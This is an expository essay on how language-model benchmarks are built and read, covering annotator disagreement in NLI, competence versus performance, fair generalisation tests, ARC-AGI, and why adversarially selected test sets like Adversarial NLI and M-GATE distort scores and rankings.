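Most pairs had a single cluster, but in 20% of pairs, a second cluster held more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two descriptions differed, the mixture generally predicted the held-out judgements better. In one pair with aaccordingly large second cluster, people disagreed over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. In another, they disagreed over whether a person who confesses to something must be telling the truth.

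In a smaller experiment, people disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their judgements was 0.34 when they compared two words on their own, 0.41 when the words were in sentences, and 0.56 when a full paragraph came before the sentences. For example, people generally agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided that it didn't, while a smaller group still thought that it might.

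Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the extra variance. Tiredness is less likely to explain separate clusters. The evidence for such clusters about doubled between words and sentences, but hardly changed when people saw the paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this experiment exploratory.

The majority answer also depends partly on the instructions annotators receive and on who the annotators are. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski converted the slider positions into labels by dividing the slider into three equal parts, the new majority matched the published label for 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of the MultiNLI pairs. This conversion is crude and probably explains some of the mismatch.

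Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that an NLI system should predict the whole distribution of human answers. For the burrito, that might mean 80% no and 20% yes. Systems trained on single labels don't learn to do this. BERT's probabilities were far from the human proportions even on pairs where its most probable answer matched the majority's.

Bowman and Dahl point out that this kind of scoring needs many more judgements per item. A less demanding option is to discard disputed items. Another is to write questions that the dispute can't affect, such as multiple-choice questions in which one answer is debatable and the others are clearly wrong. If the options for Ed's lunch are a sandwich, a bowl of soup and a slice of cake, a competent system should pick the sandwich.

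A stable second cluster of answers may still be a common mistake rather than a second legitimate reading. A system that reproduced the human distribution on the bat-and-ball problem would be wrong as often as people are. Statistics can show that a disagreement is real, but somebody has to judge whether it comes from ambiguity or error. In arithmetic, that person can use a rule to show that the majority is wrong, but for the meaning of "sandwich" they have little to go on beyond how people use the word and what the answer is for.

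### Competence and performance

Even when everybody accepts the label, a wrong answer doesn't prove that a system lacks the ability being tested. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished between competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, and performance, how somebody uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

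In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, although psychologists depend on it. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but this may only reflect poor control of their hands. In experiments, they stare longer at an object floating in the air than at a supported one, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall.

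The distinction can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons fairer, each taken from experiments on image recognition:

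- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog while people notice nothing, perhaps because their eyes can't detect the changes. When researchers designed changes that had to fool programs fitted with a model of the human retina, the altered cat looked like a dog to people as well, at least when they saw it briefly.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some programs label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from a few of the same labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
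- **Adapt the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but below a certain size their accuracy collapses. Programs showed no such collapse on patches chosen for people, but they did on patches chosen for programs.

One failure remained after these checks. Nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Human eyesight couldn't explain the gap, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so Firestone accepts it as a real difference.

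### What counts as a fair test of a language model?

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a normative standard, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence, for example by memorising answers. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers are much slower to consider that a competent model can fail.

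A model may fail a test because of how the question is asked. To find out whether a model knows that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied", a researcher can ask it which sentence is better or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the model doesn't also have to understand a question about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can track a person's false belief. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may fail because it can't reply in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability.

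Unequal preparation can distort comparisons too. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Models may also need more computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that repeats its internal calculations a variable number of times. In one item, somebody puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something is too big. The model preferred "jars" as the missing word after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. The same caution applies to Sato's result that GPT-5.2 couldn't reliably tell whether a short string contained an odd number of 1s, since the model had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps.

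Researchers sometimes disagree about which demands are incidental. Language models did well on puzzles that continue a pattern of letters, but worse when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order. One group concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy in general. Another replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without tools. Whether counting is part of the ability or an incidental demand depends on how one defines analogical reasoning.

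Human mistakes deserve the same treatment as machine mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is reasonable to excuse people's errors as slips while expecting near-perfect scores from models. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes anthropofabulation, the bias of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, even the crowdworkers who had passed the trivial control questions scored only 76% on HANS.

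Millière and Rathkopf warn against a second bias, dismissing a model's success because it used a method that people don't. A system that has memorised a long list of sums isn't competent at addition, but one that has learned a general method is, even if no person adds that way. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for research but not as a requirement for competence. Linzen wants systems that generalise as people do, but a test like HANS doesn't require that. It checks only the answers, so any method that handles sentence structure correctly will pass.

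The danger is that a system's defender can blame any failure on the test conditions. Firestone's examples suggest a reasonable safeguard, which is to identify the condition being blamed, change it and see whether the failure disappears. If it doesn't, the excuse is much weaker. The excuse also applies only to claims about ability. Someone who relies on a system needs it to work under the conditions in which they use it, so a model that can't produce the answer under those conditions has still failed, even if it has the underlying ability.

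### Can a test blame a system for what nobody taught it?

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) add another condition in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They argue that a test is fair only if the system's training data contained enough information to support the generalisation the test requires. Otherwise, the system may fail because of gaps in the data that no system could have overcome.

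"Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference" uses a simple learning program to define fair training data. The program is told which parts of each problem combine with which, and it memorises what each operation does to each input. Training data are fair if this program can learn the task perfectly from them. Data that show every operation with every input it can receive meet this standard.

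Their smallest example comes from logic. Each sentence has the form "if A, then B", where A is true (T) or false (F). B is also a truth value, but with an operator in front of it: "not" reverses the value and "same" leaves it alone. There are eight such sentences, and four are enough for training:

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| if T, then same F | if T, then not T |
| if T, then not F | if T, then same T |
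| if F, then not T | if F, then not F |
| if F, then same T | if F, then same F |

The sentence "if T, then not T" isn't in the program's training data, but the program can infer that it is false, because "not T" is F in the third training sentence and "if T, then F" is false in the first. If the training data had no examples of "not" in front of T, "not" could either reverse every value or always produce T. Both rules would fit the data, so a system could guess the wrong one without making a reasoning error.

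Geiger and colleagues built a much larger NLI task on the same principle. In a typical pair, the premise that every tall kid happily kicks every rock entails the hypothesis that no tall kid fails to kick some large rock. They trained six kinds of neural network on 500,000 pairs, together with labels for the phrases inside each pair. On new pairs, where guessing would score about 33%, four standard designs scored between 47 and 54%. The other two, which combined the premise and hypothesis phrase by phrase, scored 80 and 90%. Since the data were fair by their definition, Geiger and colleagues blamed the standard designs for the low scores. All six networks failed without the phrase labels, but that test was unfair by the same definition. They also called some earlier tests unfair, including one that required networks to apply logical laws to combinations of words like "not all" and "some" that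 were absent from the training data.

One objection is that training data never determine an answer by themselves, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. The data in the table determine the answer only for a learner that already knows how the sentences divide into parts. A different learner could match all four training sentences and still give other answers on the test. So the definition of fairness includes a view of how a competent learner should generalise.

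Another objection draws on Linzen's observation that people would probably start any language task by assuming that grammar matters, and that it would be hard to persuade them to ignore it. They don't need NLI examples to learn that the order of "judge" and "lawyer" makes a difference. If a system is claimed to understand English, a gap in its NLI training data is a poor excuse, because it was meant to bring that understanding to the task.

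How much a test's fairness matters depends on what the test is meant to judge. Someone comparing two model designs needs to know that the training data gave both a chance to learn what it tests. For example, BERT failed HANS after training on MultiNLI but mostly passed after training on extra examples. The design could therefore learn the rule, and the original failure came from the combination of BERT and MultiNLI. But someone who wants to use the trained system only needs to know that it makes errors such as confusing the judge with the lawyer.

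Today's models learn from so much text that researchers can rarely check which questions it settles. This hardly matters for ordinary grammar, because any large collection of English contains ample evidence of it. But a question can still be unfair if the answer depends on a convention that differs between tasks. How a model should classify a burrito depends on whether it is preparing a tax return or taking an order, and the benchmark's builder can specify the task in the instructions.

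### ARC-AGI and what people can solve

ARC-AGI, one of the best-known current benchmarks, takes its standard from people. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The examples in a task always fit more than one rule, as the objection to Geiger and colleagues implies. Chollet addressed this by relying on a short list of assumptions people share from an early age, such as that objects persist and can be counted. The intended rule is the one that someone with those assumptions would find natural.

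For the second version, released in March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation tested more than 400 people in person. It kept a task in the evaluation sets only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The foundation could therefore report that people can solve all the tasks, in the sense that some people had solved each one, but the average participant solved only about 60%.

The number of people who try a task affects how demanding this rule is. Suppose that only one person in five can solve a certain task and that ten people attempt it. The chance that at least two succeed is

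1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 62%

so a task that defeats most people would often qualify. That is reasonable evidence that a task is solvable and that its rule isn't arbitrary. It is weak evidence that any competent person should solve it.

The foundation also excluded from the new evaluation sets tasks that had been solved in a 2020 competition by brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of possible rules. The exclusion was principled, since such a search doesn't show the kind of reasoning that the benchmark is meant to measure. But it is still adversarial filtering, so ARC-AGI-2 combines a human standard for what is solvable with a filter based on what machines had solved.

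When ARC-AGI-2 came out, leading models solved only a few per cent of its tasks. In February 2026, Google reported a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, well above the average human participant. The third version, released in March 2026, requires systems to work out the rules of small games by playing them. Leading models scored under 1% at its launch, but much stronger models have appeared since.

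### Do adversarial datasets avoid the question?

A benchmark builder who collects a model's failures doesn't have to list in advance what a competent system should know. But someone still has to decide which answers are correct, because an answer counts as a failure only if it differs from the correct one. In Adversarial NLI, the crowdworkers who wrote and verified the items decided, so the standard was roughly the majority answer among a very small number of people.

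That number matters for sentences that people understand in different ways. Suppose that a share *s* of readers would accept the writer's label. Two verifiers check it, and a third decides if only one of them agrees. If they answer independently, the chance that they confirm the label is

*s*² + 2*s*²(1 − *s*) = *s*²(3 − 2*s*)

A label that 70% of readers accept will pass about 78% of the time, and one that only 40% accept will still pass about 35% of the time. A confirmed label shows that a few careful people agreed with the writer, which is enough for most sentences. But for the fifth of sentence pairs in which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a second cluster, other verifiers might have confirmed a different answer.

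The correct label for the item about melee weapons depends on the standard. Manning's approach supports the item's label, contradiction, because readers naturally take a description of melee weapons as hand-to-hand weapons to rule out ranged combat. A stricter definition, of the kind Zaenen and colleagues wanted, would make the pair neutral. The model's output was "entailment", which is wrong by either standard. If it had been "neutral", the same procedure would have recorded a failure, even though that answer would have been right by the stricter standard.

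The builder of a normative test has to argue that a competent system should be able to solve each kind of item. Adversarial collection doesn't require this judgement. The verifiers of Adversarial NLI only had to say which label was correct, not whether missing it would matter. An error caused by not knowing the phrase "laid waste to" therefore counts as much as one caused by confusing who did what to whom, and whoever reads the score has to decide which failures are serious.

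## What a low score means when every question was chosen because a model failed it

The adversary in round 2 of Adversarial NLI scored 19.3% on its own round, well below the 33% expected from guessing. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that such a score can't be used to judge a model's ability, though a reader could easily conclude from it that the model was worse than useless at inference. The paper uses "underclaiming" for research that makes current systems look less capable than they are.

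### Any model that makes mistakes can score zero

Bowman argues that a model will score zero on a test made up only of its own mistakes, however rare those mistakes are. Very similar models will make many of the same mistakes, so they will also do badly, whatever their ability. Because careful people disagree about some labels, one could even build a test on which a careful person scores zero. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

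Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 ordinary items correctly. It scores 0% on a test made of the other five. A weaker model that answers only 60 correctly also scores 0% on a test made of its own 40 failures, even though it makes eight times as many mistakes on the original 100.

Now suppose that a new model takes the five-item test and gets one item right, for a score of 20%. It could have answered anywhere from 1 to 96 of the original 100 items correctly, because the test leaves out the other 95. In general,

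score on the old model's failures = 1 − p(new model wrong | old model wrong)

If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the new model would score about as well on the five items as on ordinary ones. A much lower score means both models tend to fail the same items, either because the models are alike or because those items are hard for most models. A model closely related to the old one could therefore score 20% on the test and still answer 96% of ordinary items correctly.

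The same thing can happen to people. A careful reader who understands a few words differently from the majority might get three of the 100 items "wrong" and would then score 0% on a test made of those three. Jia and Liang saw a milder version of this effect when they kept only the worst of several groups' answers.

"Meaningless" accurately describes the adversary's own score, which the builder fixes in advance by choosing items the adversary fails. The word is slightly too strong for other models' scores, because a model that gets 95% on items that a strong adversary failed clearly doesn't share most of that adversary's weaknesses, though it may have others. Bowman also treats whether such tests can compare models as a separate question.

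He extends the warning to adversarial filtering. Le Bras and colleagues filtered with fairly weak models, so stronger models don't automatically score zero on what remains. But the filter can still lower scores by any amount, for reasons unrelated to the skill the dataset is meant to test. The fall from 92% to 62% on filtered SNLI depends partly on how many easy items the algorithm removed.

### What would make the score meaningful

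Bowman's argument requires only that a model's mistakes exist, not that they are easy to find. A builder can therefore recover some information by reporting how much searching it took. If writers produce ordinary items and a model gets a share *e* of them wrong, they need on average

items written per failure = 1/*e*

To collect 1,000 failures, question writers would have to write about 20,000 items for a model that is right 95% of the time and 2,500 for a model that is right 60% of the time. Each model would score 0% on the test made from its own failures, but readers could tell which model was harder to write failing questions for from the number of items written.

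For Adversarial NLI, the verified error rate is the share of all the writers' attempts that fooled the model and whose labels other people confirmed. It doesn't estimate the model's error rate on ordinary questions, because the writers were targeting the model's weaknesses.

To estimate ordinary accuracy, the builder needs a comparison set that no model's answers have shaped. If a share *f* of all items defeated the adversary, then for any model

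accuracy on all items = *f* × score on the failures + (1 − *f*) × score on the rest

In the example, *f* is 5%, so a score of 20% on the failures adds one percentage point to the new model's overall accuracy. The rest of its accuracy depends on items that an adversarial test leaves out. The most useful comparison set would be a random sample of all the items the same writers produced, because it would differ from the adversarial test only in how the items were selected.

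### Conclusions that Adversarial NLI couldn't support

When Bowman sampled papers that cite Adversarial NLI, he easily found some that didn't mention how its items were selected. One, by Talmor and colleagues, cited it for the claim that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". Another, by Hidey and colleagues, cited it as showing that numerical reasoning is difficult for models.

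Both claims might be true, but the test set can't establish either. About 41% of the round 1 development items involve numbers or dates. That could be because the model was bad at numbers, or because writers working from Wikipedia passages full of dates wrote many items about them. To tell which, a researcher would need the failure rate for each type:

failure rate for a type = failures of that type / all items of that type written

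If writers tried 1,000 numerical items and the model failed 100 of them, its failure rate would be 10%. If they tried only 200 and it failed the same 100, the rate would be 50%, but the test set would be identical.

Bowman also criticises a well-known 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Bender and colleagues described adversarial filtering as a careful way to remove misleading clues, and cited the resulting low scores as evidence that the models had no real understanding of language. In a fourth paper, Liu and colleagues warned that models like BERT may fail catastrophically "in adversarial scenarios". Bowman calls this claim trivial but easy to misread, since the evidence was the scores of adversary models on questions collected because those same models failed them. He gives examples of these misreadings but doesn't estimate how common they were.

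### Old failures and current systems

Bowman's criticism of Linzen concerns the age of the evidence. In the 2020 paper that proposed normative evaluation, Linzen wrote that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike people, on examples that differ from their training data. Linzen cited Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment with misleading sentences in support. But the systems in that experiment were built before pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large amount of general text, became standard. By the time Linzen was writing, newer models had cut the error rates roughly in half:

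| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | One random misleading sentence | The worst of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

Bowman is right that the citation was out of date. It used results from obsolete systems to support a claim about current ones, which made the problem look larger than it was. Linzen's general point is still fairly well supported, even by these figures. A random misleading sentence lowered XLNet's score by 12 points, compared with about three for people in the original study. Linzen could also have cited HANS, which BERT had failed only a year earlier.

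The delay was common. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Newer models can do much better. On the Winograd questions in SuperGLUE, BERT did slightly worse than chance when it learned from few examples, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, scored 96%. The latest research on models' weaknesses may therefore cover an older generation of models than the latest research on their successes.

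Bowman worries mainly that underclaiming will damage researchers' credibility. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist that the system doesn't understand language. The company may then ignore the same researchers when they correctly warn that the system is biased. Bowman also thinks that people will prepare badly for more capable systems if they underestimate the ones they have.

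He therefore proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was deliberately set up to trick that model or one like it. He asks for this only when researchers report failures, because an old failure is a poorer guide to current models than an old success. Developers usually try to preserve successes from one generation of models to the next and to get rid of failures.

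### M-GATE, an adversarial test of grammar in 30 languages

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measures in several ways how much the selection of items can affect a benchmark's scores. The benchmark tests translation and grammar in 30 languages, from English and Chinese to Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. All three authors work for RWS, a company that sells translation and AI services.

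Only the grammar test is adversarial. It has 100 sentences for each language, half of them with a grammatical error. The model sees one sentence at a time and must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it contains a grammar or spelling mistake. One Finnish sentence, meaning "We were supposed to go to Thailand", uses "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan". The error-free sentences can be tricky too. *How well do AI models really master different languages?*, a tcworld article on the launch, gives an English example that sounds wrong but is correct: "Everything I told you is what I thought I had said I would."

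Three professional linguists per language wrote the sentences. They typed each one into an app that ran it through five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. A sentence qualified if at least two models misjudged it, and the linguists were paid only for sentences that qualified. Burkert and colleagues left out the companies' flagship models so that the test wouldn't be tailored to the quirks of the strongest systems.

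The pay gave linguists a reason to submit doubtful sentences, so the other two linguists for the language checked each one. They saw the intended answer and the explanation but not which models had answered incorrectly, and either could reject the sentence. About 83% of the sentences passed. The instructions also required every error to be indisputable according to the language's recognised authorities. M-GATE therefore selects sentences adversarially and labels them by a strict normative standard.

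The researchers then selected again from the roughly 110 to 140 valid candidates in each language, keeping the 50 hardest sentences with an error and the 50 hardest without. They judged difficulty mainly by how many panel models had gotten each sentence wrong. They made small adjustments to balance sentence length and broke the remaining ties by preferring sentences that two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, more often got wrong.

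### Scores at and below chance

The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of errors that the model flagged and FN the number it missed. TN is the number of correct sentences it accepted and FP the number it wrongly flagged. When half the sentences contain errors and the model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, this simplifies to

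MCC = 2 × accuracy − 1

Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models, many at several settings. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, reached an MCC of 0.36, which corresponds to about 68% of answers right. Even at their best settings, 29 of the 53 models scored at or below chance, and the median was −0.02. The lowest score was −0.34, for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

A model that knew no grammar and guessed would score about zero, so ignorance can't explain a score of −0.34. Burkert and colleagues attribute it to how the sentences were selected. The linguists kept sentences that the panel got wrong, so a model that tends to agree with the panel will be wrong more often than one that guesses. No Alibaba model was on the panel, but Qwen3-235B apparently made many of the same mistakes.

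The effect is clear when the sentences are grouped by how many panel models they had tricked:

| Panel models tricked | Median model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.35 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The groups don't contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences, so the exact values matter less than the trend. The best models' scores range from about 0.5 to just below zero, depending on how strictly the sentences were selected. The main score of 0.36 depends on the mix of sentences in the benchmark, so a builder could have raised or lowered it by choosing a different mix.

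For the same reason, scores can't show which languages models handle best. Nearly all models scored at or below chance on the Japanese and Polish sentences, while most scored above chance on the Nepali and Kinyarwanda ones. But each language has its own sentences, selected as the hardest its three linguists could supply. Burkert and colleagues warn against comparing languages on this test.

The researchers draw one general conclusion about the models' mistakes, which is that the results suggest a tendency to let errors through. On average, the models flagged only 44% of the errors but accepted 54% of the correct sentences. The selection could produce this pattern by itself, because the sentences that tricked the most panel models more often contained errors. The researchers also point out that in most languages, linguists had more trouble finding correct sentences that models would wrongly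 flag than incorrect ones that models would accept. That supports their view, but the linguists also had more help finding the incorrect sentences, since the instructions sent them to published lists of common mistakes.

### A comparison set selected for ease

To find out how much of the difficulty came from the selection, Burkert and colleagues tested five model configurations on another 541 sentences. The linguists had also written and approved these sentences, but the benchmark didn't include them.

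| Model | MCC on the comparison sentences | MCC on the benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 | 0.84 |

The comparison sentences were also selected using model results, but in the opposite direction. Burkert and colleagues describe them as typical errors with "no adversarial selection at all", yet they included a sentence only if at least four of the five panel models had judged it correctly. Other models will therefore tend to judge these sentences correctly too.

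Suppose that linguists write 100 sentences, of which 40 trick at least two panel models and 60 trick one or none. A new model judges 50% of the 40 correctly and 95% of the 60. Its accuracy on everything the linguists wrote is

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 95% = 77%

Comparing the two groups makes the selection appear to lower the model's score by 45 points, but the drop is 27 points when measured against the full 100 sentences. The gaps of 0.53 to 0.84 in the table are overstated in the same way, and readers can't correct them from the published figures. A random sample of the sentences that linguists typed into the app, before anyone knew how the models would answer, would have given a fairer comparison.

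The comparison rules out reading the benchmark as evidence that the five models have no general ability to detect grammatical errors. Without that ability, they wouldn't have scored 0.68 to 0.94 even on an easy set of this kind. But these scores don't show how well the models would check everyday text either. The linguists wrote the sentences to try to trick models, so everyday mistakes might be even easier to detect, and far fewer than half the sentences in everyday text may contain an error.

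Burkert and colleagues built many of the sentences around mistakes that native speakers often make, so ordinary speakers would presumably get some of them wrong. Bowman's point that a person could also do badly on a test of this kind therefore applies here, but nobody has measured how people score on these sentences.

### Do relatives of the panel models score lower?

M-GATE also provides a test of Bowman's claim that models similar to the adversary inherit its low score. The panel models came from five companies, whose other models take the benchmark too. For each company in turn, the researchers kept only the sentences that had tricked at least two of the other four panel models, so that these sentences would have qualified without that company's model. They rescored every model on this smaller set and calculated

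shift = average change for the company's models − average change for all other models

A positive shift means that the company's models had been at a disadvantage because one of them, or a relative, was on the panel.

| Company | Model on the panel | Sentences left, of 3,000 | Shift in MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 2,196 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | 2,198 | +0.07 |
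| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 2,299 | +0.07 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 2,405 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2,298 | −0.01 |

The shift for xAI comes entirely from other xAI models, because Grok 4.1 Fast isn't among the ranked models. For Meta and DeepSeek, the shift remained about as large when the researchers left out each family's panel model. Bowman was therefore right about three of the five families. The two exceptions suggest that having the same maker is a poor measure of how similar models are. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI's later models may no longer make the same mistakes.

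Burkert and colleagues conclude that the panel's composition doesn't explain the scores of the strongest models, most of which come from Google and OpenAI. Their check supports this only narrowly, because it compares each family with the rest and so can't detect a disadvantage that the selection imposed on all models alike. Each sentence in the smaller sets was still one that at least two models had failed. The check also doesn't change the tie-breaking, which went against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

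### "Worse than a coin flip"

The M-GATE paper states that its grammar scores don't estimate how well models handle ordinary text. RWS's publicity was less careful. The company announced the benchmark in a press release titled *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026), though the full headline adds "in some languages". In tcworld's article, Burkert calls it an "uncomfortable truth" that some of the most capable models do worse than random guessing in certain languages.

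The article describes the sentences as tricky but doesn't mention that linguists kept them because models had misjudged them. A company choosing a model for Fijian customers would learn from it that GPT-5.5 falls below chance on Fijian grammar and that Meta's Muse Spark scores 23%. Random guessing would almost never score as low as 23 out of 100, which strongly suggests that the model shares the panel's mistakes. The score doesn't mean that the model would do worse than random guessing at checking the company's Fijian text.

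The publicity names the models and makes clear that they are among the best available, which meets two of the three requirements in Bowman's reporting rule. It leaves out that the test was built to trick models like them, the kind of omission the rule was meant to prevent.

### Matching the claim to the test

Much of the confusion comes from using one kind of evidence for three different claims:

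| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The model sometimes fails | One confirmed failure, however anyone found it |
| The model usually succeeds | A random sample of the tasks it will face |
| The model lacks the ability | Consistent failure on controlled items that test this ability, under several fair conditions |

M-GATE is good evidence that leading models sometimes misjudge grammar. That matters to anyone who wants a model to approve legal or medical text without human review, because the model would have to catch subtle mistakes as well as obvious ones. Burkert and colleagues advise against using current models this way. Their results justify caution, but a company would still need to know how often such mistakes occur in its own documents.

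A random sample can answer that, as long as the buyer also decides how consistent the model has to be. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. The top five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the versions in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. Some drop is unavoidable even if mistakes are unrelated, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right with a probability of

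0.97⁴ ≈ 89%

All five models usually succeeded, but none succeeded every time. M-GATE's grammar scores are also unstable. At the models' default settings, which allow answers to vary, the best and worst of three runs in the same language typically differed by 22 percentage points in accuracy.

To show that a model lacks an ability, a researcher has to rule out other reasons for its failures. M-GATE isn't designed for this. Each linguist could use a particular error in at most two sentences, which keeps the test varied but leaves too few examples to establish that a model hasn't learned a given rule. Burkert and colleagues also note that a model's yes-or-no answers may not reflect everything it has learned about grammar. To test whether a model has learned how Finnish forms "to Thailand", a researcher would need many pairs of sentences that differ only in that ending, with different place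 names and several ways of asking the question. If the model still did no better than chance, that would be good evidence that it hasn't learned the rule, and the result wouldn't depend on which models had failed the sentences before.

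## Whether questions chosen against one model can rank others

If a test contains only questions that one model, the adversary, got wrong, the adversary scores about zero on it however good it is, but other models' scores can vary widely. Many leaderboard readers care more about the order of the models than about their scores, so such a test could still be useful if better models rank higher on it.

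### Shared errors and the order of models

Call the adversary A and another model B. As before, B's expected score on the items that A failed is

score of B = 1 − p(B wrong | A wrong) = 1 − p(both wrong) / p(A wrong)

Suppose people write 1,000 ordinary items and model A gets 50 of them wrong. Model B also gets 50 wrong, including 30 of the items A failed. Model C gets 100 wrong, but its errors are unrelated to A's, so it fails only a tenth of the items A failed, or 5.

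| Model | All 1,000 items | The 50 items A failed | The other 950 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 95% | 40% | 97.9% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% |

C makes twice as many mistakes as B, yet it leads by 50 points on the adversarial test. None of the labels are wrong, and a larger test of the same kind would give the same result.

To see when the order can be trusted, it helps to split B's errors on the test into two factors:

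p(B wrong | A wrong) = p(B wrong) × overlap

overlap = p(both wrong) / (p(A wrong) × p(B wrong))

The overlap is 1 if two models' errors are unrelated, as with A and C. For A and B it is 12, since 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. B makes half as many mistakes as C, so it would rank above C if its overlap with A were less than twice C's. For two models that are right 95% and 94% of the time, the order reverses if the better model's overlap is more than 20% higher. Adversarial tests are therefore least reliable for comparing models of similar ability, which is often what people want a leaderboard for.

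The order could reverse if B shares A's particular weaknesses, for instance because both learned from the same data. Some items are hard for every model, but these alone wouldn't reverse the order, because a better model would still fail fewer of them.

Recent models share many mistakes, and some pairs share far more than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models both answer such a question incorrectly, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often than weak ones did, even when they came from different developers.

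This is evidence that models share weaknesses, but the formula depends on how often two models fail the same item, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes shared failures from matching wrong answers. Its estimate of how much agreement to expect starts with the chance that both models are wrong when at least one of them is. That chance is 43% for A and B (30 of 70 items) and 3% for A and C (5 of 145). The estimate then adjusts for wrong options that nearly every model chooses.

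*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how different the two quantities can be. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the best model was wrong on 9.5% of the questions, while a combined vote of all fifteen models was wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one other model was right on more than four-fifths of the best model's failures. A test made up of the best model's failures would rank it below all the others.

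### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl warn that such tests encourage researchers to build models that are "different without being better". A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the adversary, or just by making different ones, because the test lacks the items that would reveal them. A developer could exploit this deliberately by training a model on none of the text that the adversary learned from. But a team that happens to use unusual training data or an unusual design gets the same advantage, and may believe it has made a discovery.

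This conflicts with their main requirement for a benchmark, validity. If one system scores significantly higher than another, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. They think a valid benchmark must cover the full range of language in its domain, have a plausible way of testing every skill the task requires, and contain so few artefacts that no system can get near human scores without those skills.

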